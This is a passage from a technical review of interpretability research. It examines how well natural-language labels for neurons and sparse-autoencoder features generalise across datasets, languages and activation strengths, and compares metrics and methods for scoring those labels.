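Researchers hoped that SAE features would have more consistent meanings than neurons, and several studies from 2026 tested feature labels on text from other sources. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained an SAE on a system that searches medical literature. A language model wrote labels based on texts from one medical collection, and another copy of the model used the same labels to predict whether features would be active on texts from that collection and five others. The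 average correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.44 on the original collection and 0.23 to 0.33 on the others. The SAE had also been trained on the original collection, so the correlation may have dropped partly because the features themselves were less consistent on the other texts.

Part of such a difference can be noise. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) labeled and scored SAE features from two language models using four text collections: the Pile, general web text, Wikipedia and computer code. Average scores were similar across the four, but the scores of individual features were not. Only 2% to 41% of the variation in scores, depending on the scoring method, came from lasting differences between features. Some inconsistency is expected, because a feature for program code will do badly on Wikipedia. But drawing new examples from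 the same collection often changed the scores as much as switching collections did. A feature that scores well on one collection and badly on another may therefore have the same meaning in both.

A controlled test changes the form of a text but keeps its meaning. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to study AI systems scientifically, recommends such tests, in which the proposed explanation should still hold but competing shortcuts should not. Serbian suits this kind of test because it has two alphabets, Latin and Cyrillic, and a program can convert one into the other without changing a word. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian through Gemma-3-27B, a Google language model. It selected SAE features that were active on both the English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, and whose Neuronpedia labels described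 a topic. A feature labeled "Olympic athletes", for example, should be active on a sentence about a Polish skier in any language.

| Layer | Inactive on reworded English | Inactive on original Russian | Inactive on Serbian, Latin | Inactive on Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15% | 17% | 21% | 21% |
| 31 | 9% | 14% | 20% | 23% |
| 40 | 9% | 16% | 22% | 26% |
| 53 | 7% | 15% | 26% | 35% |

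In layer 53, features missed the Serbian sentences about four times as often as the reworded English ones. Part of this gap comes from how the features were selected, since each had already been active on the English original and a Russian version. Karne therefore calls the differences between languages upper bounds. The selection does not favor either alphabet, so it cannot explain why features missed Cyrillic more often than Latin. Serbian in Cyrillic is probably the rarest of the four forms in the model's training data.

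Some of the misses may be harmless. The study recorded only the features active on the last token of each sentence, so a feature that was active earlier counted as a miss. A related feature may also have been active instead, as happened with the Arabic prefix "al-". But a person who used the "Olympic athletes" feature to search Serbian text would still overlook the Cyrillic sentence about the skier. When Karne checked a sample of the features that had missed a sentence, most of their labels fit their top-activating examples, so those examples did not reveal the misses.

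## What the weaker activations respond to

The person who labeled the dog neuron looked at 20 photographs, but the neuron was active on 1,000. Most published labels are based on a similarly small share of the inputs that activate the unit, whichever probe dataset they come from. This would not matter much if the neuron's activations on the other 980 photographs hardly affected the network's output, or if those photographs showed the same thing as the top 20. Researchers have checked both possibilities, mainly for image classifiers and SAE features.

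### How much of the effect comes from the top images

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured the effect of every channel in ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They set one channel at a time to zero and recorded how the result changed for each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The impact of channel $k$ on an image $x$ with correct class $y$ is

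$$I_k(x, y) = \frac{\Delta \mathrm{Acc}_k(x, y) - \Delta L_k(x, y)}{2}.$$

Here $\Delta \mathrm{Acc}_k$ is a score for each image divided by the number of images the full network gets right. The score is 1 if the network gets the image right only with the channel, −1 if it gets it right only without the channel, and 0 otherwise. $\Delta L_k$ is the difference the channel makes to the loss, divided by the total loss over all images. The loss is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. A positive impact means that the channel helps.

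They then sorted the images by the channel's average activation and defined *Top Impact* as the share of the total effect that comes from the top fraction $\beta$ of the images. With $D$ for the full set of images and $T_\beta$ for the top fraction, this is

$$\mathrm{TI}_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{x \in T_\beta} |I_k(x, y)|}{\sum_{x \in D} |I_k(x, y)|}.$$

If every image mattered equally, Top Impact would equal $\beta$.

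| Top images included | Share of effect, first layer | Share of effect, last stage | Share of effect, all channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

MILAN labels a unit from 15 images, so its labels describe inputs that carry 0.26% of the average channel's effect. The standard version of CLIP-Dissect uses 100 images, which carry 1.5%.

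The 15 images that activate a unit most strongly have, on average, almost nine times the effect of a typical image and about 19 times the effect of an image from the bottom half. They are a sensible choice if a researcher can look at only 15 images. But more than two thirds of the total effect comes from images outside the top 10%, and a label based on the top 15 may not describe those images.

Setting a channel to zero may exaggerate how much of its effect comes from weak activations. If a channel has an activation of about 0.4 on nearly every image, later layers will have adapted to that value during training. Removing it can then change the output everywhere, even if the 0.4 carries no information about the picture. Replacing the activation with its average would avoid this problem.

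La Rosa and colleagues also found that weaker activations affect the output. They masked one of their five activation ranges at a time and counted how often the network's prediction changed. Masking the weakest range changed 9.7% of predictions, each of the three middle ranges 11.6% to 12.9%, and the strongest 13.8%. Masking only the top 0.5% of activations, the part that network dissection labels, changed 12.9%. So a few strong activations affected about as many predictions as a range of moderate ones, which fits the Top Impact results.

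### Different labels at different strengths

For the weakest range, La Rosa and colleagues got lists of colors, such as "black OR blue OR grey". They got labels of this kind for every range when they ran the same method on untrained networks, whose weights are random, so the lists don't show that the units weakly detect colors. They call these *default labels*, because the search returns them when the activations are random. A range with a default label counts as *unspecialized*.

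| Activation range | Unspecialized in ResNet18 | Unspecialized in DenseNet161 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest values) | 93% | 5% |
| 2 | 37% | 60% |
| 3 | 1% | 95% |
| 4 | 0% | 30% |
| 5 (highest values) | 0% | 5% |

The percentages come from 128 randomly chosen units. Values near zero fall in range 1 for the ResNet18 layer, which has no negative activations, and in range 3 for the DenseNet layer, which has some. In both networks, activations near zero usually have default labels, and those further from zero usually have more specific ones. In DenseNet, the most negative activations also usually have more specific labels, but a set of top-activating examples would never show them.

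A range with a default label may still be meaningful. The unit may respond to something that nobody annotated, and a wide range favors colors for the same arithmetic reasons as any large mask. Ranges 3 and 4 of ResNet18 almost never had default labels, which is more informative. Although these activations are well below the top, they follow the annotated concepts more closely than random activations do.

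In many units, the weaker activations match a more general version of the top label. They tend to go with concepts like "building" or "sky", while stronger activations go with more specific objects. Unit 455, for example, responds to streets at every level, but in more specific settings as its activation rises. Weak activations also often surround the object that the strong ones cover. A label from the top examples is too narrow for these units but still identifies the right subject. It is misleading for units like 368, whose labels in different activation ranges are about windmills, closets and amusement parks.

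Mu and Andreas had looked only at the top activations and found unrelated concepts in the labels of 31% of units. La Rosa and colleagues read the labels for all five ranges and judged about 85% of units to be polysemantic, a count they call subjective. The higher figure doesn't show that weak activations are more mixed than strong ones, because more labels mean more chances to find something unrelated. If each range independently had a 31% chance of including unrelated concepts, $1 - 0.69^5$, or about 84%, of units would have at least one such range. Still, only about 15% of units had related labels across all five ranges, so a single theme rarely describes everything a unit responds to.

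Oikarinen and Weng divided the activations of each neuron in the last stage of ResNet-50 into eight equal steps from zero to the maximum and plotted which ImageNet classes appeared at each step. Neuron 140 responded to birds at every step, although the kinds of bird changed. Neuron 136 responded to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dogs and similar animals at lower ones, and the existing labeling methods they compared missed the dogs. Sled dogs may connect the two themes, but a person who knew only the label "skiing" would not expect the neuron to be active on dogs.

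People also find weaker activations harder to predict than the extremes Borowski and colleagues tested. Oikarinen and Weng cite a later study by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), which found that people can often understand a neuron's very highest activations, but that the task quickly becomes difficult when it includes more of the neuron's activation range.

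*Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) also tests labels at the extremes, for 205 neurons in V4, an area of the monkey visual cortex. The researchers used a computer model of each neuron to pick the 15 most and 15 least activating of 1.2 million images, and a language model described what excited the neuron and what suppressed it. Images generated from the descriptions of what excited each neuron pushed the predicted responses of 96% of the neurons above the 95th percentile for natural images. Images generated from the descriptions of what suppressed each neuron pushed those of 98% below the 5th percentile. Random images did so for about 10%. The low end of a neuron's range can therefore have its own meaning, but this test does not show whether the descriptions predict the 90% of responses in between.

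### Weak activations of SAE features

SAE training keeps each feature at zero on most inputs and is meant to separate concepts that share neurons, so feature labels might stay accurate at weaker activations than neuron labels do. The Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues studied only partly supports this, since the share of Arabic tokens fell from 98% at high activations to 25% where the feature was barely active. Still, 25% is about 190 times the share of Arabic in the training data.

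Most concepts are harder to check than Arabic script. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. They chose four features with straightforward labels: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated how well about 1,000 activating examples fit each label. The strongly activating examples all fit well, but the fit worsened as the activations weakened, as in the earlier study.

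The weak activations were often related to the label. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. The transit feature was weakly active on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts, which involve passing through something but have no connection to trains. Templeton and colleagues picked these features because they were easy to label, so the results don't show how well a typical label holds up.

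They suggest several explanations for the decline. The strength of an activation might represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or the feature might respond most to central examples and less to related ones. The SAE might not separate features cleanly, and features whose directions overlap might interfere with each other. The label could also be slightly wrong in a way that only shows at low activations. If strength represents confidence, "Golden Gate Bridge" is the right label at every level, but if the feature represents landmarks in general, with the bridge as its best example, the label is too narrow.

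Huben and colleagues report a similar pattern for an SAE feature that responds to apostrophes. Most of its activations, especially the strong ones, were on apostrophes, while the weaker ones included other punctuation. The paper compares the feature with the single dimension of the model's activations that best represents apostrophes. Apostrophes made up a large share of that dimension's strongest activations but accounted for very little of its middle and low activations. For these two units at least, the SAE feature's weak activations were easier to describe than the dimension's.

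Huben and colleagues also tested whether labels based on top examples could predict activations across the whole range. Their usual score mixes top-activating and random excerpts. When they used only random excerpts, the scores were much lower, but SAE features still scored higher than other directions, particularly in the early layers. The drop is hard to interpret because each score used only ten excerpts of 64 tokens. A sample this small will usually contain no strong activation of a rare feature, so the score measures only whether the label can predict small differences among weak activations. Huben and colleagues therefore expect random samples of this size to underestimate how good the labels are.

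Paulo and colleagues tested labels on examples from the whole activation range. For each of more than 500 features from a Google language model, they used ten activating excerpts from each tenth of the range and 100 excerpts on which the feature was inactive. A language model then used only the feature's label to judge which excerpts activated it. With labels written from the top excerpts, the model was best at ruling out inactive excerpts but missed many of the weakly activating ones. With labels written from a broader sample, its accuracy also fell toward the bottom of the range, but by less. Testing on top examples alone would not have shown this difference.

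### Are weak activations only noise?

One reply to these findings is that a label does not need to cover weak activations. Templeton and colleagues don't expect very weak activations to be especially meaningful, and they write that the strongest ones affect the model's behavior most.

Superposition gives a reason to expect some noise. Suppose a layer's activations $\mathbf{x}$ are a sum of directions $\mathbf{d}_j$ of length 1, each present with strength $f_j$. Measuring how much of direction $i$ is present gives

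$$\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j \, (\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j).$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other concepts. If 50 of them are present with strength 1, and each overlaps with direction $i$ by 0.05 or −0.05 at random, the sum will typically be about $0.05\sqrt{50}$, or 0.35. Interference alone could therefore explain a measured value of 0.3, but not 5. Huben and colleagues point out that many small overlaps should add up to a roughly normal distribution, so real concepts should stand out by their rare large values. In their data, features with a longer tail of large activations tended to have better-scoring labels, but the correlation was only about 0.2.

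An SAE can remove some of this interference by subtracting a constant and setting anything below zero to zero. Templeton and colleagues observed that also setting small feature activations to zero can make features more specific without making the reconstruction of the original activations much worse. This is fairly good evidence that the weakest feature activations contribute little to the reconstruction.

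The ablation results show that the reply does not apply equally well to neurons and channels. A ResNet-50 channel has most of its effect outside its top 10% of images, so an account based only on those top images misses most of what the channel does. But noise can also change a network's output. Top Impact uses absolute values, so an activation that helps on half of the images and hurts on the other half counts as much as one that always helps. The measure therefore shows that weaker activations affect the output, but not that they mean anything. The specific labels in the middle activation ranges of ResNet18 are better evidence of meaning.

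Weak activations can have a larger total effect than strong ones, even if each has a smaller effect, because there may be many more of them. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on 100 tokens and an activation of 1 on 5,000 tokens, and its effect is proportional to its activation. The weak activations then have five times as much effect in total. We can't tell from the Top Impact figures whether this happens with SAE features, because those figures come from channels that are active on far more inputs.

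How much this matters depends on what a person uses the label for. Someone searching for texts about the Golden Gate Bridge can ignore activations below some level. But explaining why a model gave a particular answer may require knowing what a weakly active feature was responding to, and the label is least reliable for weak activations.

### Labels that cover more of the range

Oikarinen and Weng propose labeling a neuron with a weighted sum of concepts instead of a single one. Such a *linear explanation* predicts the neuron's activation on an image $x$ as

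$$s(x) = b + \sum_i w_i \, P(c_i \mid x),$$

where $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ is in the image, $w_i$ is its weight, and $b$ is a constant. For one channel in ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect gave the label "lobster" and network dissection gave "hand". The linear explanation was 2.45 × "decapod crustacean" + 1.30 × "wind instrument" + 0.47. It predicts an activation of 2.92 for a crab, 1.77 for a flute and 0.47 for a picture with neither. The label therefore includes the weaker theme and also says how much weaker it is.

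The method finds the concepts and weights in four steps:

1. Estimate how likely each concept is to be present in each probe image. The estimates come either from human labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP.
2. On 70% of the images, fit a weighted sum that predicts the neuron's activation, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
3. Build a short label from the concepts with the largest weights. At each step, try ten of them and add the one that improves the prediction most. Stop at ten concepts, or when the correlation on another 10% of the images rises by less than 0.02.
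4. Test the label on the remaining 20%.

For the last stage of ResNet-50, the labels averaged between four and five concepts. To score them, a different SigLIP model predicted each neuron's activations on the test images from its label alone. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and real activations.

| Method | ResNet-50, trained on objects | ResNet-18, trained on scenes |
|---|---|---|
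| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Network dissection | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Linear explanation, human labels | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Linear explanation, SigLIP | 0.38 | 0.44 |

Using SigLIP models for both writing and scoring gives the last method an advantage. When CLIP did the scoring, the method's result for ResNet-50 fell to 0.30, still well above CLIP-Dissect's 0.17. The older methods did not aim to predict the whole range of activations, so their low scores mainly show how much a label for the top activations leaves out.

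Linear explanations also miss most of the variation in activation, since a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of it. In a stricter test, Oikarinen and Weng replaced the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the network's loss changed. Perfect predictions would score 1, and using the neuron's average activation for every image would score 0. Linear explanations scored 0.07 and CLIP-Dissect 0.02. Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that better labels or a better scoring model could raise these scores, but they believe much of the problem is that many neurons have no simple description.

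La Rosa and colleagues instead give each activation range its own label. This shows where one theme gives way to another, but five formulas of up to three concepts each can add up to 15 concepts per unit. Oikarinen and Weng consider this too hard to understand and argue that a weighted sum is about as complete and much simpler. But a weighted sum can only add up the effects of concepts, so unlike a formula with AND, it cannot describe a unit that responds to dogs in snow but not to dogs or snow alone.

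When a language model writes the labels, the simplest change is to also show it weaker examples. Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the 40 excerpts. They scored each label by how often another model could use it to identify the texts that activate the feature, and to judge whether the right tokens were marked.

| Excerpts used to write the label | Texts judged correctly (median) | Marked tokens judged correctly (median) |
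|---|---|---|
| Top-activating only | 72% | 73% |
| Random sample of all activating excerpts | 74% | 76% |
| Sample from every part of the range | 74% | 77% |

Random labels scored 51% on both tests. Broader sampling helped by only a few percentage points, and the top excerpts did slightly better on a third score, based on the similarity between the label and the texts.

The average difference is small, but it varies widely between features. For one feature, the label based on the top excerpts was about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. The broader sample showed that the feature also responds to "buff" and the name Buffy, and the share of texts judged correctly rose from 74% to 93%. For another feature, the top excerpts were clearly about food, and the label based on them was right for 89% of the texts. With the broader sample, the labeling model missed the pattern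 and wrote a vague description of words near prepositions and articles, which was right for only 54%.

A label can avoid this trade-off by matching each theme to an activation level. GPT-4 wrote such a label for one feature that Huben and colleagues studied, describing it as responding to the number 5, with moderate to low activation for personal names and some nouns. GPT-4 saw only five of the top excerpts, but it saw the activation of every token in them, including weak activations as well as strong ones.

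## How labels are scored

In the most common check on a label, a person looks at the unit's top-activating examples and counts how many fit the label. The studies of object detectors and network dissection both use this check, which relies on the same evidence as the label itself.

Suppose a unit is active on 100 out of 100,000 photographs, all 100 show dogs, and the collection has 5,000 photographs of dogs. For the label "dog", P(dog | active) is 100%, but P(active | dog) is only 100/5,000, or 2%, and the IoU, counted in photographs, is 0.02. The unit may respond to a single breed, or to dogs catching frisbees. The top examples cannot show this because they leave out the 4,900 dog photographs that do not activate the unit.

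Papers name the two shares differently depending on what they treat as the prediction. Zhou and colleagues treat the unit as a classifier for the concept, so they call P(concept | active) precision. Huang and colleagues and Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity, which makes the same share recall. A "precision" of 98% can therefore mean either that nearly all activating images show the concept or that nearly all images of the concept activate the unit.

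### AlexNet units as classifiers

Gale and colleagues tested how well single units in AlexNet could classify images. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through the network, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded the activations of 5,210 randomly chosen units in the last three hidden layers. They then compared several measures of how selective a unit is.

Two of these measures came from studies that had reported highly selective units. One is the share of a unit's top 60 images that belong to a single class, which approximates the check by Zhou and colleagues. The other is *class-conditional mean activation selectivity*, or CCMAS:

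$$\mathrm{CCMAS} = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}},$$

where $\mu_A$ is the unit's average activation on images of class $A$ and $\mu_{\neg A}$ is its average on all other images. A value of 1 means that no other image activates the unit.

The researchers compared these with *informedness*, which treats the unit as a classifier with a threshold. It equals the hit rate (the share of class images above the threshold) minus the false-alarm rate (the share of all other images above it). A perfect classifier scores 1 and guessing scores 0. For each unit, they used the class and threshold with the highest informedness.

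Many units looked very selective by the older measures. In the second-to-last layer, fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested had a CCMAS above 0.9. Unit 1199 in the layer before fc7 had a CCMAS of 0.92, and 59 of its top 60 images showed monarch butterflies. But the dataset had 1,241 monarch butterflies, so a threshold just below the top 60 gives a hit rate of 5%. The unit's activation was zero on 72 of the butterflies.

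A lower threshold catches more butterflies but also many other images. The unit's highest informedness was 0.82, which implies a hit rate of at least 82%. Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images that activated the unit at that threshold were not monarch butterflies. They call this a false-alarm rate, but it is a share of the activating images. An informedness of 0.82 means that at most 18% of all images without butterflies can lie above the threshold. The two figures differ because butterflies make up only 0.17% of the dataset. If 12% of the other images activated the unit, there would be about 86,000 of them and at most 1,241 butterflies.

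The best unit in the study, which also responded to monarch butterflies, had an informedness of 0.91. Such a unit is good at distinguishing a monarch butterfly from a randomly chosen other image, but nearly all the images that activate it show something else. The paper again gives this share as over 99%, but with an informedness of 0.91 it cannot exceed about 98%.

CCMAS can be high for reasons that have little to do with the class. A unit that is active on only one image in the dataset has a CCMAS of 1 for that image's class. One fc7 unit scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, although neither was the most common class among its top images.

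Gale and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a "detector" is partly a matter of terminology, but suggest that a unit might reasonably qualify if, at some threshold, it had more hits than either misses or false alarms. They conclude that none of the hidden units should be called a detector. This conclusion covers only ImageNet's classes, which divide dogs into more than a hundred breeds. A perfect dog detector would do badly as a detector of any one breed, so some of the units could still have an accurate broader label.

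The researchers also tested about 50 units that network dissection had labeled "bus", using 100,000 images, of which 300 showed buses. At most, 58 of a unit's top 100 images showed buses. Several units had none, including one with the highest IoU for buses in its network. Still, 58% is almost 200 times the share of bus images in the dataset, so the best of these units were clearly related to buses.

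### Testing GPT-4's best labels

Huang and colleagues measured both shares for labels that GPT-4 had written for GPT-2 XL. They randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels with a simulation score of at least 0.8, and tested each in two ways:

- GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each into a sentence. The researchers counted how many activated the neuron.
- The researchers searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron. GPT-3.5 judged how many of these fit the label.

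On average, 64% of the phrases that fit the label activated the neuron, and 50% of the activating tokens fit the label. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of these two shares, averaged 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons scored 0.00, so GPT-4's labels did capture something about their neurons. But the labels often fit text that didn't activate the neuron and often didn't fit text that did. For example, a neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but not on "Thursday".

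The test is strict because it counts any activation above zero as active, so some of the errors may involve very weak activations. But fitting a threshold for each neuron raised the average F1 only to 0.60. The researchers also used groups of 16 neurons to predict whether a concept was present. Groups with similar labels scored 0.73, hardly more than the 0.69 for randomly chosen groups.

The F1 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with GPT-4's own scores. A weak correlation is not surprising, because GPT-4's scores for all 300 labels were between 0.8 and 1. The labels' average F1 of only 0.56 is more worrying, given those high scores.

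Huang and colleagues attribute this to *top-and-random sampling*. GPT-4's score for each label was based on five excerpts with top activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error can show up only if an excerpt contains "2001". If one in 1,000 random excerpts does, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts will is about 0.5%, so the label would almost always get a perfect score.

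### Missing labels and extra labels

Oikarinen and colleagues asked which scores distinguish a correct label from one that is too broad or too narrow. For a unit that is active only on pets, the label "animal" has a P(concept | active) of 100%, because every pet is an animal. The label "cat" has a P(active | concept) of 100%, because every cat activates the unit. IoU is 1 only for the correct label, "pet".

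They turned this into two tests. Both start from a list of which inputs contain the right concept for a unit:

- The **missing-labels test** removes a random half of the entries, as if the concept were too narrow.
- The **extra-labels test** adds random inputs until the list is twice as long, as if the concept were too broad.

In both cases the score should fall. A measure passed if the score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of the units in each test. The researchers tested 18 measures, which cover the scoring methods of 19 earlier studies, on real units from vision and language models and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly.

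The table shows their results for 12 measures on the real units. The last column adds the score of "dog" for the unit that is active on 100 of 5,000 dog photographs, assuming the unit is either on or off.

| Measure | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels | Passed | Score of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(concept \| active) | 99% | 0% | No | 1.00 |
| P(active \| concept) | 46% | 100% | No | 0.02 |
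| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | No | 0.95 |
| AUC, predicting activity from the label | 95% | 59% | No | 0.98 |
| AUC, predicting the concept from activity | 53% | 100% | No | 0.51 |
| Difference in average activation | 60% | 99% | No | 0.02 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 88% | 60% | No | 0.96 |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99% | 100% | Yes | 0.14 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Yes | 0.14 |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | Yes | 0.02 |
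| F1 | 94% | 100% | Yes | 0.04 |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Yes | 0.02 |

AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots the two conditional shares against each other as the threshold for counting the concept as present changes. INVERT uses the second AUC, whose failure on the missing-labels test is consistent with INVERT's tendency to return narrow labels. The scoring formula behind MILAN and CLIP-Dissect passed only with some settings.

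Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose that, out of 100,000 photographs, a label applies to exactly the 100 that activate a unit, and is then wrongly added to 100 more. Accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.999, and AUC to 0.9995, because nearly all the photographs still neither activate the unit nor have the label, and these count as correct. IoU falls to 0.5, F1 to 0.67 and correlation to about 0.71, because the inactive photographs don't inflate these measures. For simulated units active on more than 10% of inputs, every measure except P(concept | active) passed the extra-labels test, but SAE features are usually active on a far smaller share of inputs.

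With top-and-random sampling, correlation fails in the same way as a check of the top examples. A sample of 25 top photographs and 25 random ones will include about one dog that does not activate the unit, so the label "dog" gets a correlation of about 0.96, compared with 0.14 across all 100,000 photographs. Oversampling the top examples ensures that the sample includes strong activations, but the resulting correlation does not estimate the correlation across all inputs.

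Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the measures on units whose right label is known, such as the output neurons of classifiers. They scored each measure on how well it ranked right labels above wrong ones, from about 0 for guessing to 1. Correlation did best, at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84), and F1 and IoU (both 0.81). P(concept | active) scored 0.67 and top-and-random correlation 0.66. P(active | concept) failed the missing-labels test but still scored 0.80, so a measure with a known bias can be nearly as useful as one without it when the list contains the right label. Another weakness of cosine similarity is that it changes when a constant is added to all of a unit's activations.

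IoU passes these tests even though network dissection's cutoff of 0.04 is too low to show that a unit is a detector. The tests check whether the score falls when a label gets worse, but not how high it should be for the label to be trusted. Suppose a unit's mask and a concept have the same size and an IoU of 0.05. Removing a random half of the concept's area lowers the IoU to about 0.03, so IoU ranks the two labels correctly, but neither describes the unit well.

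### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Three scores are common for SAE features, and each uses a language model that is given the label but not the feature's activations. In *simulation*, which Bills and colleagues used, the model predicts the feature's activation on each token. Paulo and colleagues proposed two simpler tasks. In *detection*, the model predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in an excerpt. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the excerpt are marked, and the model predicts whether those tokens activate the feature.

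The same label can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection if it names the right word but not the context in which that word activates the feature. Both tasks are much cheaper than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features on 100 excerpts each with a Llama model would cost $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and at least $3,600 for simulation. They also had people rate how well 81 labels fit the texts. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

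Paulo and colleagues scored labels on equal numbers of active and inactive excerpts, and balanced samples are still standard. In *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026), Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina used ten active and ten inactive examples per neuron to score labels for a small language model in which only eight neurons per layer can be active at a time. The average accuracy was 87%, compared with 61% for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Guessing would give 50%. Because the same test was used for both models, this is good evidence that the sparse model's neurons are easier to label.

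High accuracy on a balanced sample is limited evidence that any one label is accurate. Suppose a feature is active on one in 10,000 excerpts, and its label lets a model recognize 90% of the active excerpts and reject 95% of the inactive ones. Its accuracy on a balanced sample is 92.5%. In a million excerpts, however, the model would find 90 of the 100 active ones and wrongly pick out about 50,000 others, so only about 0.2% of the excerpts it matched to the label would activate the feature.

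In practice, some labels are too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". A label that mentions only "Tom" covers every activation, and a random sample of inactive text will rarely contain "Tom", so the mistake will usually go unnoticed. In an informal check, the paper used language models to turn labels into search patterns and compared the matches with the features' activity. About half of the labels were nearly perfect, with an F1 of at least 0.995, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

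One remedy is to choose harder inactive examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds up to 50 excerpts in which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. For the related problem of one label fitting many features, *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) proposes finding the features most often active on the same texts as the tested feature, then asking a model whether the label fits the tested feature's texts better than the other features' texts. Another remedy is to keep the random sample but correct for how rarely a feature is active, as *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) does with an adjusted F1 score.

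The way a program builds its test examples can also reveal the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) analyzed 1,001 fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random features. A simple rule that ignored the label had a balanced accuracy of 97%, while the language models that had read the label reached 84%. A rule that used only the marks in the texts reached about 90%. A high fuzzing score on these examples is therefore weak evidence that the label is accurate. The paper did not find that published rankings of features are wrong, because the same cues may raise every feature's score.

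A low score can come from a bad label or from a feature that is hard to describe. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) therefore proposes measuring how interpretable a feature is without writing a label.

### Human ratings beyond the top examples

People could in principle score a label by marking where the concept occurs throughout the probe dataset. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimate that this would cost about $600 per label for 50,000 images. They found a way to estimate the correlation between a unit's activations and the concept for $2.16 per label.

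The correlation is an average over all images:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bar a_i \, \bar c_i,$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the unit's activation on image $i$ and $\bar c_i$ is the presence of the concept, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Most images contribute little to the sum. The researchers therefore use SigLIP to guess where the concept occurs, and draw images with a probability that depends mostly on the estimated size of $\bar a_i \bar c_i$. To keep the estimate from being biased, they give each image a weight that makes up for this choice. An image that was 20 times as likely to be drawn as under random sampling counts one twentieth as much. This reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13. Top-and-random sampling also favors informative inputs, but it lacks this correction.

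Raters also make mistakes. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, about 23% of the answers were wrong, which matters a lot if only a few images contain the concept. The researchers therefore combine the answers with Bayes' rule, which takes into account how common the concept is. Suppose 5% of images show it. If two out of three raters say an image does, a majority vote would count the concept as present, but the probability is only 15%. If all three say so, it is 66%. The starting estimate can be the same for every image, or it can come from SigLIP.

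In the main study, three raters judged each of 180 images per label. The labels came from five methods and covered 100 random neurons in each of two ImageNet classifiers. The study cost $2,160 in total. Every label named a single concept, including those from linear explanations, which can normally combine several. DnD and MAIA, also listed in the table, use language models to write labels.

| Labeling method | ResNet-50, with SigLIP's estimates | ViT-B-16, with SigLIP's estimates | ResNet-50, same starting estimate for all | ViT-B-16, same starting estimate for all |
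|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear explanation | 0.180 | 0.245 | 0.126 | 0.102 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.136 | 0.157 | 0.102 | 0.093 |
| INVERT | 0.147 | 0.117 | 0.098 | 0.064 |
| DnD | 0.118 | 0.090 | 0.101 | 0.069 |
| MAIA | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.088 | 0.056 |

The Linear explanations method came first in every column. The researchers think this is because only this method, of the five, was designed to fit the whole range of activations. But it also uses a SigLIP model to find its labels, which may give it an advantage in the first two columns. In the last two, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant (p = 0.06 and 0.43).

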